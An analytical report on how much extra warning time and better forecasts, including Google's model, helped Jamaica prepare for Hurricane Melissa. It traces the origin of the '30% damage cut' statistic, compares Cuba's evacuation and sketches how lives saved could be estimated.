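People do the most useful things first and eventually run out of worthwhile preparations. Willoughby modelled this with a half-life of 12 hours, so that half of the useful work is done after 12 hours, three-quarters after 24, and so on. The share completed after t hours is

1 − 2^(−t/12)

| Hours of warning | Share of useful preparation completed | Added by the last 24 hours |
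|---|---|---|
| 24 | 75% | 75 points |
| 48 | 94% | 19 points |
| 72 | 98% | 5 points |
| 96 | Over 99% | 1 point |

Willoughby weighed this benefit against the cost of warning a longer stretch of coast and found that the best warning time for an average Category 3 hurricane in the US was 31 hours.

Jamaica issued its hurricane warning 86 hours before landfall. By this formula, issuing it a day later would have prevented about 2% of the useful preparation. If preparations took twice as long in Jamaica, with a half-life of 24 hours, the delay would have prevented about 8%. Willoughby chose the half-life from experience, not from a survey, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

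A day matters much more when notice is short. The first official forecast of Category 5 winds on Jamaica's coast came 38 hours before landfall. If anyone waited for that forecast before starting a preparation, a further day's delay would have reduced the preparation's value by about a third.

### The claim that 24 hours' warning cuts damage by 30%

PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* advised people not to use the popular statistic that 24 hours' warning of a storm or heat wave "can cut the ensuing damage by 30 percent". The figure appeared in the Global Commission on Adaptation's *Adapt Now* (2019) and later in publicity for the Early Warnings for All initiative. PreventionWeb traced it through a 2012 World Bank study to a graph from 1970.

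The original work, Day (1970), *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation*, simulated river flood damage to urban homes along the Susquehanna and its tributaries in New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland. It did not cover hurricanes or heat waves. Without warning, the expected damage was about $3.04 million a year. Day assumed that with more than 24 hours' warning, every household would move all its portable belongings out of the water's reach, which reduced the expected damage by $918,000, or 30%.

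A warning of 12 to 24 hours already reduced damage by 22%. The often-quoted 30% compares a long warning with none at all, so the additional hours accounted for only 8 percentage points. In Hallegatte's reproduction of Day's curve, the reduction reaches only about 35% beyond 36 hours, which gives no reason to expect a fourth or fifth day of warning to cut damage by another 30%.

Both of Day's figures also assume that everyone responds. For four cities, Day also calculated the savings if only 25 to 75% of homeowners acted, depending on how low their homes stood. Adding together his results for those cities, the saving from a long warning falls from 34% of damage to 22%, which suggests that the response mattered as much as the length of the warning.

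Day left out deaths, businesses and industry, and a river flood doesn't tear off roofs as a hurricane does.

Other estimates for floods vary widely. Hallegatte cites one study that found a saving of 6% and another that found more than 50% with 48 hours' notice. He also cites surveys after the 2002 floods on the Elbe and Danube, in which 65% of the residents who took no precautions said they had learned of the flood too late. More time would probably have helped them. In Jamaica, the people who told reporters why they were staying gave other reasons, such as fear of burglary and poor conditions in shelters.

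### What better forecasts are worth

The best evidence on hurricanes is about forecast accuracy. In the working paper *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024, revised February 2026), Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that hit the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. For each county, they compared the forecast wind with the actual wind, the damage and the federal spending on protection and recovery.

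Counties that expected winds above 30 metres per second (58 knots) received about $36 million more in protective spending than counties that expected almost no wind. When the forecast was about 10 metres per second (19 knots) too low, a county suffered about $220 million more damage than it would have with a perfect forecast. This comparison accounts for the wind and rain the county actually had, so the extra damage suggests that people prepared too little. Molina and Rudik estimate that forecasting improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm.

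This supports the view that Google's model could help people even if no alert went out sooner. A forecast of 130 knots instead of 115 might lead to better preparation at the same hour. But Molina and Rudik averaged forecasts made one, two and three days ahead, so their results don't show what the third day adds. The results also don't show whether officials do more for a Category 5 than for a Category 3, because the top band for protective spending starts below hurricane strength. And because the spending records have no dates, some of the money counted as protective may have paid for work after landfall.

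Their results also show how costly it could be that the official forecasts still underestimated Melissa's winds. On Saturday 25 October, less than three days before landfall, NHC forecast winds of 130 knots just off Jamaica's coast, but the storm arrived with winds of 160 knots. The size of that loss in Jamaica is unknown, because the American estimates use average winds over whole counties and depend on federal aid that Jamaica doesn't have.

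FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) describes a newer model, by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson, that includes costs earlier work often left out. It counts evacuation costs, the long-term effects of forecast errors, and injuries at $133,066 each. They tested it on US military bases and found that, compared with a forecast that has no skill, a skilled forecast saved from about $200,000 per storm at small bases to more than $70 million at large ones. Jamaica already had skilled forecasts, so Google's model could account for only part of such a gain. Bases can also move aircraft and ships out of danger, which households can't do with their homes.

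### Which preparations an island can use

Most preparations have to stop before landfall, once wind and water make travel and outdoor work dangerous. With Melissa this point came especially early. Kingston's airport closed 63 hours before landfall.

The times in this table are rough. They are based on Day's flood simulation, the 48 to 72 hours that Regnier gives as typical for evacuation decisions, Molina and Rudik's examples, and what Jamaican agencies did.

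| Time needed | Preparation | Use in Jamaica |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Cover windows, store water, raise valuables off the floor, move rescue vehicles | Possible almost everywhere |
| 24 hours | Clear a ground floor, take a small community to shelters by bus, deliver generators to hospitals | Possible while roads are open |
| 48 hours | Evacuate a low-lying town, transfer hospital patients, move ships and aircraft | Possible if there is a safe place to send them |
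| 72 hours | Evacuate a large coastal city, build temporary flood barriers, bring in repair crews and supplies from abroad | Crews and supplies can fly in, but few residents can leave the island |

People on the US Gulf coast can drive inland for a day, but Jamaicans can only move to higher ground, a stronger building or the other end of the island. Moving to the other end helps only if they know which end the storm will hit.

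Jamaica's authorities had time for every task in the table. The hurricane watch came 125 hours ahead, when strong wind and rain were due within a day or two, so people already had reason to finish the 12- and 24-hour tasks. A Category 5 forecast could have added little to those tasks, but it could have helped with expensive decisions that officials would make only for an extreme storm.

NHC first forecast Category 5 at 4 p.m. on Saturday, five hours before Kingston's airport closed and 20 hours before Montego Bay's did. If it had followed most of Google's ensemble members on Friday afternoon, the forecast would have come 29 hours before the first closure and 44 hours before the second. With the extra day, for example, airlines could have taken out more visitors, and foreign agencies could have flown in more crews and supplies. But NHC was already forecasting a high-end Category 4, and it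 is unclear whether a Category 5 forecast would have led airlines and agencies to do more.

For decisions about moving hospital patients, a better track forecast would have been worth more than an earlier forecast of Category 5 strength, which could have backfired. Transferring frail patients is dangerous, so planners need to be fairly sure which hospital the storm will hit. On Saturday the official track crossed the coast nearer to Kingston than to Black River, whose hospital the hurricane later damaged. If an earlier strength forecast had led planners to act on that track, they might have kept patients in Black River, or even sent more there.

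### One day less

If every forecast, alert and decision in Jamaica had come 24 hours later, but the storm had arrived when it did, most of the preparations would still have happened. The shelters would still have had supplies about five days ahead, and hospitals would have had four days to discharge patients instead of five. The authorities would have finished moving the residents of three infirmaries on Sunday morning, which was later than ideal but probably still possible. The airports would have closed at the same times, because closure depended on the wind, but travellers and incoming crews would have had one day less to use them.

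Losing a day of warning would have hurt the compulsory evacuation most. An order on Monday would have come after the time when the state bus company expected to suspend service. The about 180 people from two Clarendon communities who went to shelters after Sunday's order might have stayed at home.

Removing Google's model would have had a much smaller effect than this. It would probably have delayed only the first official Category 5 forecast, by at most about 12 hours, and the government did not cite that forecast in any of its main decisions. The public record therefore shows no specific preparation that Jamaica would clearly have lost without the model.

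### Cuba's evacuation

Cuba evacuated far more people before the same hurricane. Hours before Melissa arrived, President Miguel Díaz-Canel announced that 735,000 people had evacuated, or one in 15 Cubans, according to a research blog at the University of Reading. In Jamaica, about one person in 500 was in an official shelter on the morning of landfall. The Jamaican figure leaves out people who went to relatives, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still very large.

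It is hard to attribute the difference between Cuba and Jamaica to better warnings in Cuba. WMO's *Brief Preliminary Report on Hurricane Melissa's passage through Eastern Cuba* says that the weather service and Civil Defense kept the population informed for a full week. Jamaicans also heard about the storm constantly. WMO reported that Evan Thompson, the head of Jamaica's weather service, joined ministers at regular televised press conferences to issue red alerts.

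Jamaica's compulsory evacuation order covered only seven communities, while Cuba's Civil Defense, which works through set phases as a hurricane approaches, moved people from many kinds of dangerous place. In Santiago de Cuba province alone, nearly 169,000 people had left coasts, mountains, riversides and areas near reservoirs by Tuesday morning, before Melissa reached Jamaica, according to CiberCuba's *Hurricane Melissa triggers the largest evacuation operation in Santiago de Cuba*.

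Cuba also faced a weaker storm. Melissa reached it with winds of 125 mph, the Red Cross reported on ReliefWeb, compared with 185 mph in Jamaica. Because the force of wind on a building rises with the square of the wind's speed, the peak force in Cuba was less than half as great. Up to 25 inches of rain still caused severe flooding, but evacuation could move people away from it. The storm affected close to 2.2 million Cubans.

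Cuba's evacuation shows that a Caribbean government could move hundreds of thousands of people with the forecasts available that week. WMO reported no deaths in Cuba, though NHC later counted one. That low toll doesn't prove that a similar evacuation would have saved most of the 45 people who died in Jamaica.

### Lives saved

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many lives earlier or better forecasts saved in Jamaica. For evacuation, the basic calculation would be

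lives saved = N × (r_home − r_away)

N is the number of people who moved only because of the better forecast, r_home is their risk of dying if they had stayed, and r_away is their risk where they went. Estimating these would take several kinds of data:

- the place, time and cause of each death, and whether the person had received a warning or an evacuation order
- a survey of households on what they did, when, and which message persuaded them
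- dated records from hospitals and disaster agencies, showing which forecast each decision relied on
- a reconstruction of the official forecasts without Google's model.

A rough estimate is possible even without these data. Melissa killed 45 people in a population of about 2.8 million, or roughly one in 60,000. If the 6,000 people in shelters on the morning of landfall had faced only that average risk at home, moving them would probably not have saved a life. Moving them would have saved ten lives only if their risk at home was about one in 600, a hundred times the average. That is plausible for people in flimsy houses on the southwestern shore, where the hurricane came ashore, but not for people in Port Royal, which escaped the worst of the wind. Only lives saved among people who would otherwise have stayed at home would count as a benefit of the model.

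Shelter counts leave out other people who may have survived because of a forecast, such as fishing crews who stayed ashore, patients whom hospitals sent home early and families who slept at a relative's stronger house.
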